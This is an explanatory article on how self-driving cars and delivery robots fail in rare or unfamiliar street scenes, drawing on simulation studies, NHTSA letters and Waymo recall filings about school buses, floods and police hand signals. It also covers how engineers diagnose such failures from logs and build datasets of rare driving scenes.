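# How robots handle rare and unexpected street scenes

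## Why ordinary streets produce scenes a robot has not seen

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. A delivery robot is a smaller machine that brings parcels or meals, often along the sidewalk. In both, the policy is the part of the software that turns sensor readings into a planned path or movement. Engineers once wrote policies largely by hand, as rules. They now train much of the policy on recorded driving, and the result is called a learned policy. The recordings mostly show ordinary streets on ordinary days. A robot with a learned policy can work for months without trouble and then fail at a corner that a newly licensed teenager could have handled.

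The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that replace the driver in a self-driving road vehicle. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest US fleet of these vehicles. The fleet grew from about 700 cars early in 2025 to nearly 4,000 in 15 metropolitan areas by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Most of the documented failures are Waymo's because it has the most cars and has filed detailed recall reports, so failure counts cannot be used to rank companies.

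### From sensor data to motion

A modular system works in stages. Perception reduces camera images, radar echoes and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to a list of objects, such as a car 30 metres ahead, a pedestrian on the left curb and a red light. Prediction forecasts where each moving object will go. Planning searches for a path that makes progress, obeys the law and stays clear of the forecast positions. A controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

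Engineers can read the lists passed between the stages, which helps after a failure. But a list can hold only the information its format allows. If the perception stage has a label for "pedestrian" but none for "person directing traffic", the planner receives only the label "pedestrian" for someone directing traffic.

An end-to-end policy does without the lists. One neural network takes in the sensor data and puts out steering commands or a short path. The simplest way to train it is imitation: the network proposes a movement for a recorded moment, and the training program adjusts the network to shrink the gap between that proposal and the recorded movement. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained their policies to minimise

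L = λ₁ · MSE(θ, θ̂) + λ₂ · MSE(g, ĝ)

where θ is the target steering angle and θ̂ the network's, g and ĝ are the same for the throttle, λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights, and MSE is the mean squared error.

Training minimises a network's mean error across its recordings, so a rare scene has little effect on the result. Suppose one training image in 500,000 shows a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A network that gets this image badly wrong and all the others right still has a very low mean error. Training therefore mostly improves how the network handles common scenes. Modular systems have the same problem, since their perception and prediction stages usually learn from the same sort of recordings.

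Real products mix the two designs. Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls the usual contrast exaggerated and notes that Waymo researchers have published a model, EMMA, that maps camera data directly to paths. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in between. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A vision-language model (VLM), which learns from both images and text, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire ahead. A decoder then forecasts what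 others will do and generates a path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He has an interest in saying so, since the standards he recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start. Some public evidence supports him, at least for planning. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 2,201 work zones from dashcam video as simulations and tested several planners in them. The planners received the exact position of everything, so perception could not be at fault, and the learned ones had trained on a million samples of mostly normal driving. Replays of the human drivers scored above 90. Purely learned planners scored between 18 and 33, a rule-based planner 53, and a learned planner with a rule-based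 safety mechanism 57.5. The results show that a planner can handle a work zone badly even when it has the exact position of every cone. None of these planners is a camera-to-steering network of the kind Tesla builds, so the experiment does not show which company's approach is better.

### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

A scene is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data the system trained on. A street can become so in three ways.

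The first kind of unfamiliar scene is one whose appearance has changed. Heavy rain spreads headlight reflections across the road and hides the lane markings, although the road, the cars and the traffic rules are the same. The second kind contains new objects. A parade float may be as large as a truck, with papier-mâché on its sides and people dancing on top, and the perception system has to classify it using labels that weren't designed for floats. The third kind is combination shift, in which the robot has seen every element before but never together.

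The following sections use this example. Cones close a robotaxi's lane for a block, so traffic in both directions has to share the other lane. A worker at the near end holds a paddle with STOP on one face and SLOW on the other, and lets one direction through at a time. The robotaxi waits at the head of the queue, facing the STOP side. It is raining, and an ambulance comes up from behind with its siren on.

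Any large collection of driving data includes cones, STOP paddles, rain and ambulances, but the usual responses to them don't work in this combination. If the car pulls to the right and stops for the ambulance, it ends up among the cones, and if it stays put for the paddle, it blocks the ambulance. The right move depends on what the worker does next and whether oncoming cars have cleared the shared lane.

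Two incidents on real streets are simpler examples of combination shift. In Denver, a Waymo drove slowly through a closed farmers' market before opening time, as The Daily Beast's *Vendors Stunned as Driverless Waymo Goes Rogue at Market* recounts. Someone had moved the barricades aside so vendors could unload, and the car followed the vendors' traffic. On a Bay Area freeway, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing all traffic while officers cleared debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Barricades and patrol cars are familiar, but barricades open only to some drivers and patrol cars that nobody may overtake are less familiar. Finding out what went wrong in the software would require the cars' logs.

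*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) sorts recorded traffic by what a road user was doing (its speed, its lane, the signs nearby) and by what others around it were doing, then withholds some combinations of these two contexts from training. A leading model's error in forecasting movement rose by 5.0% in the "closed-world" test, where both contexts had occurred in training but never in the same example (combination shift). It rose by 14.7% in the "open-world" test, where at least one of the two contexts was new.

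Combination shift may be more serious than average forecasting error suggests, because the average can stay low while a few forecasts go badly wrong, and forecasting is only one stage of driving. The effects look worse in experiments where a model actually drives. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair has a standard situation, and the other keeps the same place and traffic but changes one thing. Across seven driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes.

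The details are more telling than the average. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100, combining driving quality with success rate, and looked closely at the four strongest. Large, plainly visible obstacles of an unfamiliar type brought all four down to between 11 and 23. Familiar things in a new arrangement could be just as bad:

- One model, TransFuser++, scored 33 at construction sites and 0 once the researchers took away the main warning sign.
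- Another, PlanT 2.0, fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the sign, although the simulator gave it the true position of every object.

The construction site still blocked the lane both times. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned "a warning sign means change lanes" and had not learned to distinguish free from occupied road in general. Scores dropped by 7.2% in scenes that only required slowing down for something odd-looking, but by 53.6% in scenes that required an unusual manoeuvre, such as stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road. The larger drop occurred because the models mostly kept following the lane. The robotaxi in front of the ambulance also needs an unusual manoeuvre. The tests used research models in simulation, and the researchers do not claim that the figures apply to real streets.

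Mallak and Maalouf found that the losses from separate changes in driving conditions do not simply add up, so engineers cannot predict the effect of a combination by testing each change alone. In their simulator, moderate rain alone reduced the performance of camera-based policies by about 7%. A switch from day to night reduced it by about 31%, as did a switch from countryside to city. City and night together reduced it by 28.6%, slightly less than either alone, perhaps because street lighting makes some contours visible again. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%. Policies that used image features from large pretrained models kept their success rate above 85% with three changes at once, while those without fell below 50%. The most accurate of them needed more than two seconds per decision, far too long for a moving car, though others were much faster.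 The tests varied scene type, season, weather, light and the kind of road user nearby, but did not include situations such as a person with a paddle directing traffic against the normal rules.

### How rare is rare?

Some arithmetic helps here. The rates are invented, chosen to be easy to multiply. Suppose a car meets a work zone once every 50 miles and an active emergency vehicle once every 500, and that it rains on one mile in 20. If the three are independent, the chance that a given mile has all of them is

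1/50 × 1/500 × 1/20 = 1/500,000.

A car that drives 150 miles a day needs about nine years to cover 500,000 miles. If a scene occurs at random and on average once in that distance, the car still has a 37% chance of not meeting it in those nine years. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 42 years to cover the same distance. But a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers 600,000 miles daily and meets the scene an average of 1.2 times a day.

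| Event (invented rates) | Chance per mile | One car, 150 miles a day | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work zone | 1 in 50 | 3 a day | 12,000 a day |
| Active emergency vehicle | 1 in 500 | every 3 days or so | 1,200 a day |
| Both, in rain, if independent | 1 in 500,000 | once in 9 years | 1.2 a day |
| Both, in rain, if ambulances cluster at closures | 1 in 50,000 | once in 11 months | 12 a day |

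The last row is there because independence is a poor assumption. Wet roads lengthen braking distances and cause crashes. Crashes bring ambulances, and police or firefighters then close lanes around them. The correct formula is a chain,

P(rain) × P(closure, given rain) × P(ambulance, given closure and rain),

and the last factor can be much larger than the ambulance's overall rate. If one rainy closure in 50 has an active ambulance, instead of one mile in 500, the joint scene becomes ten times as common. The dependence can also run the other way, since some crews postpone planned roadwork when it rains. Without measured rates nobody can tell how far out the independent estimate is, but there is no reason to expect it to be right.

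Rare events also cluster, affecting many cars at once. The Star reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left nearly 1,600 Waymos frozen for at least two minutes. The July Fourth crowds of 2026 caught many cars in one neighbourhood on one evening. A fleet that averages 1.2 encounters a day could therefore go several months with few encounters and then have a hundred in one evening.

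The rainy closure with the ambulance is one scene in what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of scene that are each rare but together make up a steady share of what a fleet encounters. If there were 1,000 kinds, each as rare as that one, a single car would encounter one of them every 500 miles. In an interview with Tech Brew, Ed Olson, chief executive of the robotaxi company May Mobility, compared trying to collect them all to a game of Pokémon. He argued that this fails because the tail is so long that new situations keep arriving. A teenager fresh from driving school has seen far less than a fleet has, but copes by reasoning about what is going on.

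### The argument over "edge cases"

The industry calls such scenes "edge cases". Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, described them to Tech Brew as "the unknowns", and Olson's example was a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. The Star defines them as unscripted situations that no one trained the cars to handle. A situation can fit that definition and still be common for everyone else on the road. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on autonomous vehicles and policy at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in the same report that some edge cases for the vehicles are a normal weekend for the city.

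On 8 July 2026, the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". NHTSA (2026) reported a clear pattern of interference with police, firefighters and paramedics. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called the inability to detect these scenes and respond properly a "functional insufficiency". The letter does not define the term, which safety engineers generally use for a function that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

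Whether a blocked ambulance is called an edge case or a functional insufficiency determines who has to act. Calling it an edge case implies that the event was unusual and the system is basically sound. The company studies the incident and improves the software in its own time, while remote staff, fire crews and city officials deal with the next one. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, took roughly this position in telling The Star that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded and that those that did occur informed improvements. Calling it a functional insufficiency means that the system lacks something it needed before it went on the road. The developer then has to supply it, and the regulator has grounds to act if the developer does not. NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately, announced meetings by the end of the month and mentioned its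 enforcement powers.

Karp's claim may well be true without answering the complaint, because a fire department has to deal with the total number of incidents, not the rate per mile that a company looks at. Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars to nearly 4,000. If each car drives as much as before, the rate per mile has to fall by more than 80% to keep the total level.

NHTSA has the stronger argument about emergency scenes as a class. Even at the invented rate in the table, a fleet of 4,000 cars meets an active emergency vehicle 1,200 times a day, which is not rare. The companies are right that a particular scene, with this closure and this worker in this rain, may be new to every car they own. But a city needs the car to make way for an ambulance whatever else is happening, and a developer cannot meet that requirement by adding last month's incident to the training data. Nor can it easily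 exclude such scenes from the ADS's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and times for which it designed the system. It can leave out snow or freeways, but not ambulances, because they go wherever people live.

The letter does not prescribe a method. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described two ways to comply: better technology, or more remote staff who can get a car out of the way quickly. It also reported that NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, doubts that remote staff can solve the problem. He told The Star that the cars often do not detect that they are in trouble, so they do not request help.

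## Finding out why a robot failed

Koopman's doubt concerns cars that do not detect their own trouble. Investigators can use the car's log to check whether that happened in a particular incident. The log is a time-stamped record of the car's sensor data and how each stage of the software interpreted it. A bystander's video rarely helps. Suppose the robotaxi at the head of the queue moves off in the rain while the worker's paddle still shows STOP, and meets an oncoming car in the shared lane. The cause could be spray on a lens, a misread paddle, a wrong forecast of the oncoming car's movement, or a rule that put making way for the ambulance above waiting. These failures look the same on video, but each needs a different repair. A team that guesses may collect pictures of paddles for months even though the car read the paddle correctly.

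### Six questions for the log

Engineers can work through six questions in the order that information flows through the software. The table applies them to the robotaxi that drove past the paddle.

| Question | What the log shows if the answer is no | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors pick up the hazard? | Nothing usable where the worker stood, because of spray on the lens or a rain filter that threw the lidar points away | Clean, move or add sensors; adjust the filter |
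| Did the software classify it correctly? | A "pedestrian" with no paddle, or a paddle read as SLOW, with the worker in plain view | More labelled examples, or a new label if the format lacks one |
| Did the software remember it? | A correct STOP entry that vanishes when a van hides the worker | Stored instructions, with rules for cancelling them |
| Did it predict the others correctly? | A forecast in which the oncoming car turns off before the shared lane | A better forecasting model, or several forecasts per car instead of one |
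| Did it rank the competing rules correctly? | A path that waits, among the candidates, with a worse score than the path that moves off | Changed priorities or weights |
| Did it have a suitable action? | No good path among the candidates | A new manoeuvre, a safer way of stopping, or a narrower ODD |

The order matters because each stage works on the output of the one before. But engineers shouldn't stop at the first fault they find, since a later stage may have one too. To check, they can correct the faulty entry by hand, changing "pedestrian" to "worker showing STOP", and rerun the later stages on the same recording. If the car now waits, the wrong label alone was enough to cause the failure. If it still moves off, better labels would not have prevented the incident. The rerun needs a simulator in which other traffic reacts, because the recording doesn't show how traffic would respond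 once the car behaves differently.

Forecasting faults are easy to miss because the car may have detected and labelled everything correctly. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo once recalled its cars because they could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. More pictures of tow trucks might not have helped.

An end-to-end policy has no lists to inspect, so engineers have to experiment with its input. They can edit the recorded images so that the paddle shows SLOW, or disappears, and see whether the proposed path changes. If it doesn't, the network was not using the paddle. Gerstenecker and colleagues did much the same in simulation by removing the cones or the warning sign. These edits show which parts of a scene affect the output, but not why. It is also harder to tell a ranking error from a missing action when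 the network proposes only one path.

All this depends on the car having recorded the right things. On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of demands about its cars' behaviour near school buses, and the list is a fair guide to what a developer should keep. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for:

- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it;
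- the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, synchronised with that video;
- the exact software version, and whether the car was inside its ODD or running in a degraded state;
- the time of any request for remote assistance, with video of what the remote staff did;
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

The last item is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate, rather than to explain any one failure. NHTSA also asked for the "failure mode" and the "failure mechanism" separately. Engineers generally use "failure mode" for what went wrong (the car passed the bus) and "failure mechanism" for how it happened. A developer should add the paths that the planner evaluated and rejected, with their scores, since the questions about ranking and action can't be answered without them.

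### School buses: a courtesy that overrode a stop

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In the autumn of 2025, several Waymos stopped but then drove on while the signals were still showing. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Manufacturers use Part 573 reports to notify the agency of safety defects.

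Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. The driverless software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how its cars predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle nearby, and set off to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

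Judged by the six questions, sensing and classification seem to have worked, because the cars did slow or stop. The prediction was wrong because a bus letting children on or off isn't trying to get past anyone. The ranking was also wrong, because even a car that is in a school bus's way has to stay where it is. The courtesy feature and the new prediction method could each have looked sound when tested alone. A team that checked the new method only for average forecasting error could have recorded an improvement.

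The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent, traced the behaviour and wrote a software change. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release it ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, after every car had the new software.

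The repair changed the ranking so that moving off to avoid blocking another vehicle no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo did not say in the filing whether it had also corrected the prediction. Repairing the ranking first makes sense, because the new ranking applies whatever the prediction stage outputs. But it can't simply be extended to every instruction to stop. The robotaxi stopped at the worker's paddle in front of the ambulance may have to move once the worker lets it.

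Media reports of a slightly different incident had prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The recall filing does not mention this incident, so the mechanism that Waymo described may not explain it.

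### After the school-bus repair

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the new software made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. The cars were still receiving the software until the 17th, which weakens these incidents as evidence against the repair. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, put the district's total at 19. Education Week (2026) reported that the total had reached 23 by late January and that a district spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall.

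The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gave an unusually clear public account of one of the January cases in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise it from elsewhere. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus.

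As in the autumn, a car stopped for a school bus and then set off too soon, but this time the cause was that a person had misclassified the bus. Waymo's November repair governs what a car does once the software has classified the bus as showing its signals, so it does not apply after a "No". The incident therefore shows that the same violation can happen in at least two ways, one of which the recall filing described. It does not show that the repair was faulty.

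On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a completed recall has worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA is examining whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's account of the agency's opening document, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), says NHTSA marked the incident totals as confidential. A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

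"Most" is hard to interpret without the totals, because a repair can remove most of a problem even if most of the recorded cases come after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and about 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. If incidents had continued at 30% of their old weekly number throughout those 35 weeks, they would have added up to 10.5 weeks' worth at the old rate, compared with nine before the repair, so slightly more than half would still have come after it.

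Waymo's reply weakens that reading. If the incidents stopped in March, as the citations did, then the incidents after the repair outnumbered the earlier ones in only about 15 school weeks, so the weekly number had fallen by less than 40%. This estimate is rough because citations are not the same as incidents, the fleet was growing, and the agency may have counted over different dates. The number of stopped buses that the cars encountered before and after the repair, which NHTSA requested in December 2025, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

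### Flooded roads: the car detected the water and drove in

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be too deep to cross.

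The sensors evidently detected the water, but the form's field for the cause is blank, and several faults are possible. The software may have been unable to judge the water's depth, a classification failure. It may have judged the danger correctly but given it too little weight. Or it may have had no good action available, such as stopping early and turning round.

The mention of higher-speed roads may be a clue to the ranking. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, F the cost of driving into deep water and S the cost of stopping when the road was passable after all. Stopping is the better choice when

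p × F > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p > S / (S + F).

As an invented example, if driving into deep water is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop once p, the probability of deep water, passes 1/21, or about 5%. Stopping in a lane is more dangerous on a fast road, where the next driver may not brake in time. If deep water is only four times as bad as a needless stop there, the threshold rises to 20%, and a car that puts the risk at 10% will slow down but keep going. That would match what happened in San Antonio, but nothing in the filing confirms that Waymo's software weighs the harms this way. If it does, the fault might lie in the size of S, the harm assigned to a needless stop, or in a poor estimate of p, and these need different repairs.

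Waymo's immediate response left the question open. On the day of the incident, it narrowed the ODD to keep its cars out of conditions with a raised risk of a flooded, higher-speed road. It used weather-related controls to restrict when the cars may operate and map changes to restrict where. The filing does not give the amount of rain that triggers the limits or the roads they cover.

Limits of this kind can take effect within hours, which is their great advantage over new software. But they don't change what a car does when it reaches deep water, and they fail if a storm arrives without a forecast or floods a road that nobody had marked. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that after the recall, a Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and the company paused its service there. Engadget describes the earlier measure as a software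 update, but the filing describes only changes to when and where the cars could drive.

It is unclear whether Waymo has supplied a final remedy. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA listed the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report describing it. Waymo said that month that it was working on additional software safeguards. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentioned only those planned safeguards and the weather limits.

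On 18 November, San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five Waymo robotaxis stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before it suspended the service at around 11 a.m.

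The reports describe more than one kind of trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers across two lanes, blocking one of the few lanes still passable. The car was right to stop, as the San Antonio car should have done, but it stopped in a bad place, so the most likely failure is that it had no suitable action to take afterward. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car as disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. It may have driven in as the San Antonio car did, or the water may have risen around it. A passenger in a third car told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had stopped at a flooded intersection, and that Waymo's staff tried and failed for half an hour to move it before they got it into the right-hand lane.

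Several outlets agree that the cars got stuck in the water, but they don't establish that the recalled defect was responsible. That defect concerns higher-speed roads and cars that fail to stop, and at least one of the cars that got stuck had stopped. Waymo paused the service again on 23 November, this time before the next storms arrived.

### A police officer hidden from view

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, one over intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand and the other over closed freeway lanes. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. NHTSA's number for the hand-signal recall is 26E087.

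The filing describes a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped completely at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. These last details come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site and not the best source. Its version fits the shorter Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in which the officer was "temporarily obstructed" after the car had followed directions.

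A traffic light shows its instruction for as long as the instruction lasts, so a car that fails to detect the colour for a moment can read it again. An officer's raised hand may last a second, but the order stands until the officer changes it, even if the officer has turned to deal with someone else. The software therefore has to keep the order stored after the gesture has ended.

The difference can be written down. A policy that uses only the present moment computes its action as

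a(t) = π(o(t)),

where o(t) is the sensor data at time t and π is the policy. When a bus fills the view, o(t) can be the same whether an officer has just ordered the car to stop or no officer was ever there. The same input gives the same output. Such a policy can't get both situations right, however much data it trains on. The way out is a stored state m(t), which the software updates at each step from its previous value:

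m(t) = f(m(t−1), o(t)) and a(t) = π(o(t), m(t)).

Some networks take in the last few seconds of sensor data instead of a single moment. They can still lose track of an object if a long truck in slow traffic hides it for longer than that.

The software has to store the order and also treat a blocked view differently from an empty street. Suppose it estimates a 98% chance that the order still stands, or odds of 49 to 1. While a bus blocks the view, the car can't see the officer whether or not the order stands, so the odds should stay the same. Now suppose the bus has gone and the car detects no one in the officer's spot. If officers stay in place while their orders stand, and the detector misses a visible officer one time in 20, a single clear look cuts the odds to 2.45 to 1, or about 71%. That is a good reason to look again before moving. A program that handles "not visible" and "not there"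 alike will lower the odds even while the bus blocks the view, and the car will leave without evidence that the order has ended.

The order also has to end at some point. A car that keeps waiting for an officer who left ten minutes ago blocks the intersection, and fire departments already complain about this. The stored entry needs to include who gave the order, which traffic it applied to and what would cancel it. A new signal from the officer or a colleague would cancel it, as would a clear view of the intersection with no officers left and the lights working. Engineers should test the repair with an officer who disappears behind a truck for 20 seconds and with one who leaves.

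The roadworks example has the same problem. When the ambulance pulls past the robotaxi, it can hide the worker and the paddle just when the case for moving is strongest. The software has to keep obeying the STOP sign while the paddle is hidden.

AutoSpies concluded that the car "apparently forgot" the order. It may have, but a log could instead show that the order was still stored but ranked below the clear intersection, or that it had expired on a timer. The car probably also failed to allow for traffic it couldn't see, which it ought to do whenever it enters an intersection past a large obstruction, whether or not a police officer is present. Remembering the order correctly would have kept the car at the line, but it might also have avoided the collision by anticipating the hidden traffic.

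Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, six months after it. By comparison, the school-bus change reached its first cars about six weeks after the first known event. Reuters reported that the new update is meant to improve how the cars respond to manual commands, but not how it works. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA over how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

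### What recall filings leave out

The law requires manufacturers to describe a defect, its risk and its remedy in these filings, but they seldom explain why the software behaved as it did. The cause field is blank in both the school-bus and flood reports, though Waymo put much of the explanation elsewhere in the school-bus report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, explains that the car wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Those failures occur at different steps, and the filing doesn't specify which occurred.

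None of the three cases establishes that a learned component was at fault. The "changes to the method for predicting" in the school-bus report could mean a retrained network, a new kind of network or a few lines of hand-written code. The priority given to moving out of the way could be a rule or a learned preference, and the repair depends on which it is. Engineers can edit a hand-written rule directly, and more recordings of school buses won't change it. If a network learned the preference from recorded driving, engineers have to find or build scenes that teach it otherwise, then check that retraining hasn't made something else worse.

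All three cases are Waymo's, but the six questions apply equally well to the reports that other operators must file under the same federal rule when they recall an automated driving system in the United States. Someone deciding whether to approve or buy a robot can get better evidence than recall reports by requiring the developer to supply, for each of the robot's last ten failures, the kind of evidence that NHTSA demanded in December 2025. They can then check whether each repair was made to the step that failed.

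## Collecting rare scenes from recorded driving

If a log shows that a learned component failed because it had seen too few examples, engineers need more of them, and the easiest place to look is the driving that the fleet has already recorded. At the invented rate used earlier, a car meets an ambulance at a rainy lane closure once in 500,000 miles, so finding 50 such scenes means searching about 25 million miles of recordings, most of which show routine driving such as following another car.

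Three published datasets show how developers collect rare scenes. Waymo built the first from its own driving logs (Xu, Lin and colleagues, *WOD-E2E*, 2025). A group led by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany recorded the second, KITScenes LongTail (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, 2026). The robotaxi developer Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, made the largest (Huang, Liu and colleagues, *nuReasoning*, 2026).

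| | WOD-E2E | KITScenes LongTail | nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 4,021 of 20 seconds | 1,000 of 9 seconds | 20,000 of 20 seconds |
| Source | Waymo's logs, with and without a human driving | Two years of drives in south-west Germany | Motional's logs from several US cities |
| Selection | Rules and a multimodal model, then people | Routes chosen for road works, then filters for rare events | A VLM's score from 1 to 10, then experts |
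| Training / validation / test | 2,037 / 479 / 1,505 | 500 / 100 / 400 | 17,000 / 2,000 / 1,000 |

Xu and colleagues give their total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds come to 22.3 hours.

### From a definition to a test set

A team collecting rare scenes first has to decide what counts as rare. Wagner and colleagues used nuScenes, an older public dataset from Boston and Singapore, as their baseline for normal driving. They ranked its conditions from most to least common and treated everything beyond the first 80% as long tail. Night driving counts as rare under this rule because about 88% of nuScenes scenes take place by day. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h also counts, because the nuScenes cars reached only about 60 km/h. Other teams can easily apply the rule, but it measures rarity against one collection of city drives, so it counts fast overtaking as rare even though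 many German commuters do it on the motorway every morning.

Xu and colleagues wrote criteria for 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. A construction scene qualifies if, for example, a closure changes the car's route or a person in uniform directs traffic. A special-vehicle scene must include an emergency vehicle that blocks the road or requires the car to pull over.

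Huang and colleagues required an unusual object to make the recording car react, for example by braking, waiting or changing lanes. This rule excludes an ambulance parked harmlessly on a side street, but it also gives a low score to a scene in which the car should have stopped and drove on, because the car's behaviour did not change. Motional's clips come from human driving (Kannan, 2026, *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*), and people usually do react. A developer who applied the same rule to a driverless fleet could discard the failures it most needs.

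A car produces more sensor data than most companies can afford to keep, so its software typically holds the last minute or so and saves it only when triggered by an event such as hard braking or a request for remote assistance. These triggers miss the cases that worry Koopman, in which the car does not detect that it is in trouble. A traffic citation or a fire crew's complaint can supply the time and place of such a case, which the company can use to find the recording if it still has it. A research group with a few cars can instead seek out rare scenes, as Wagner and colleagues did by adjusting their routes to pass many construction zones and intersections.

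Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's archive using rules based on the position and track of each object, which Waymo's software had already labelled. They also used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to look for particular rare objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed these miles and kept 30% of them.

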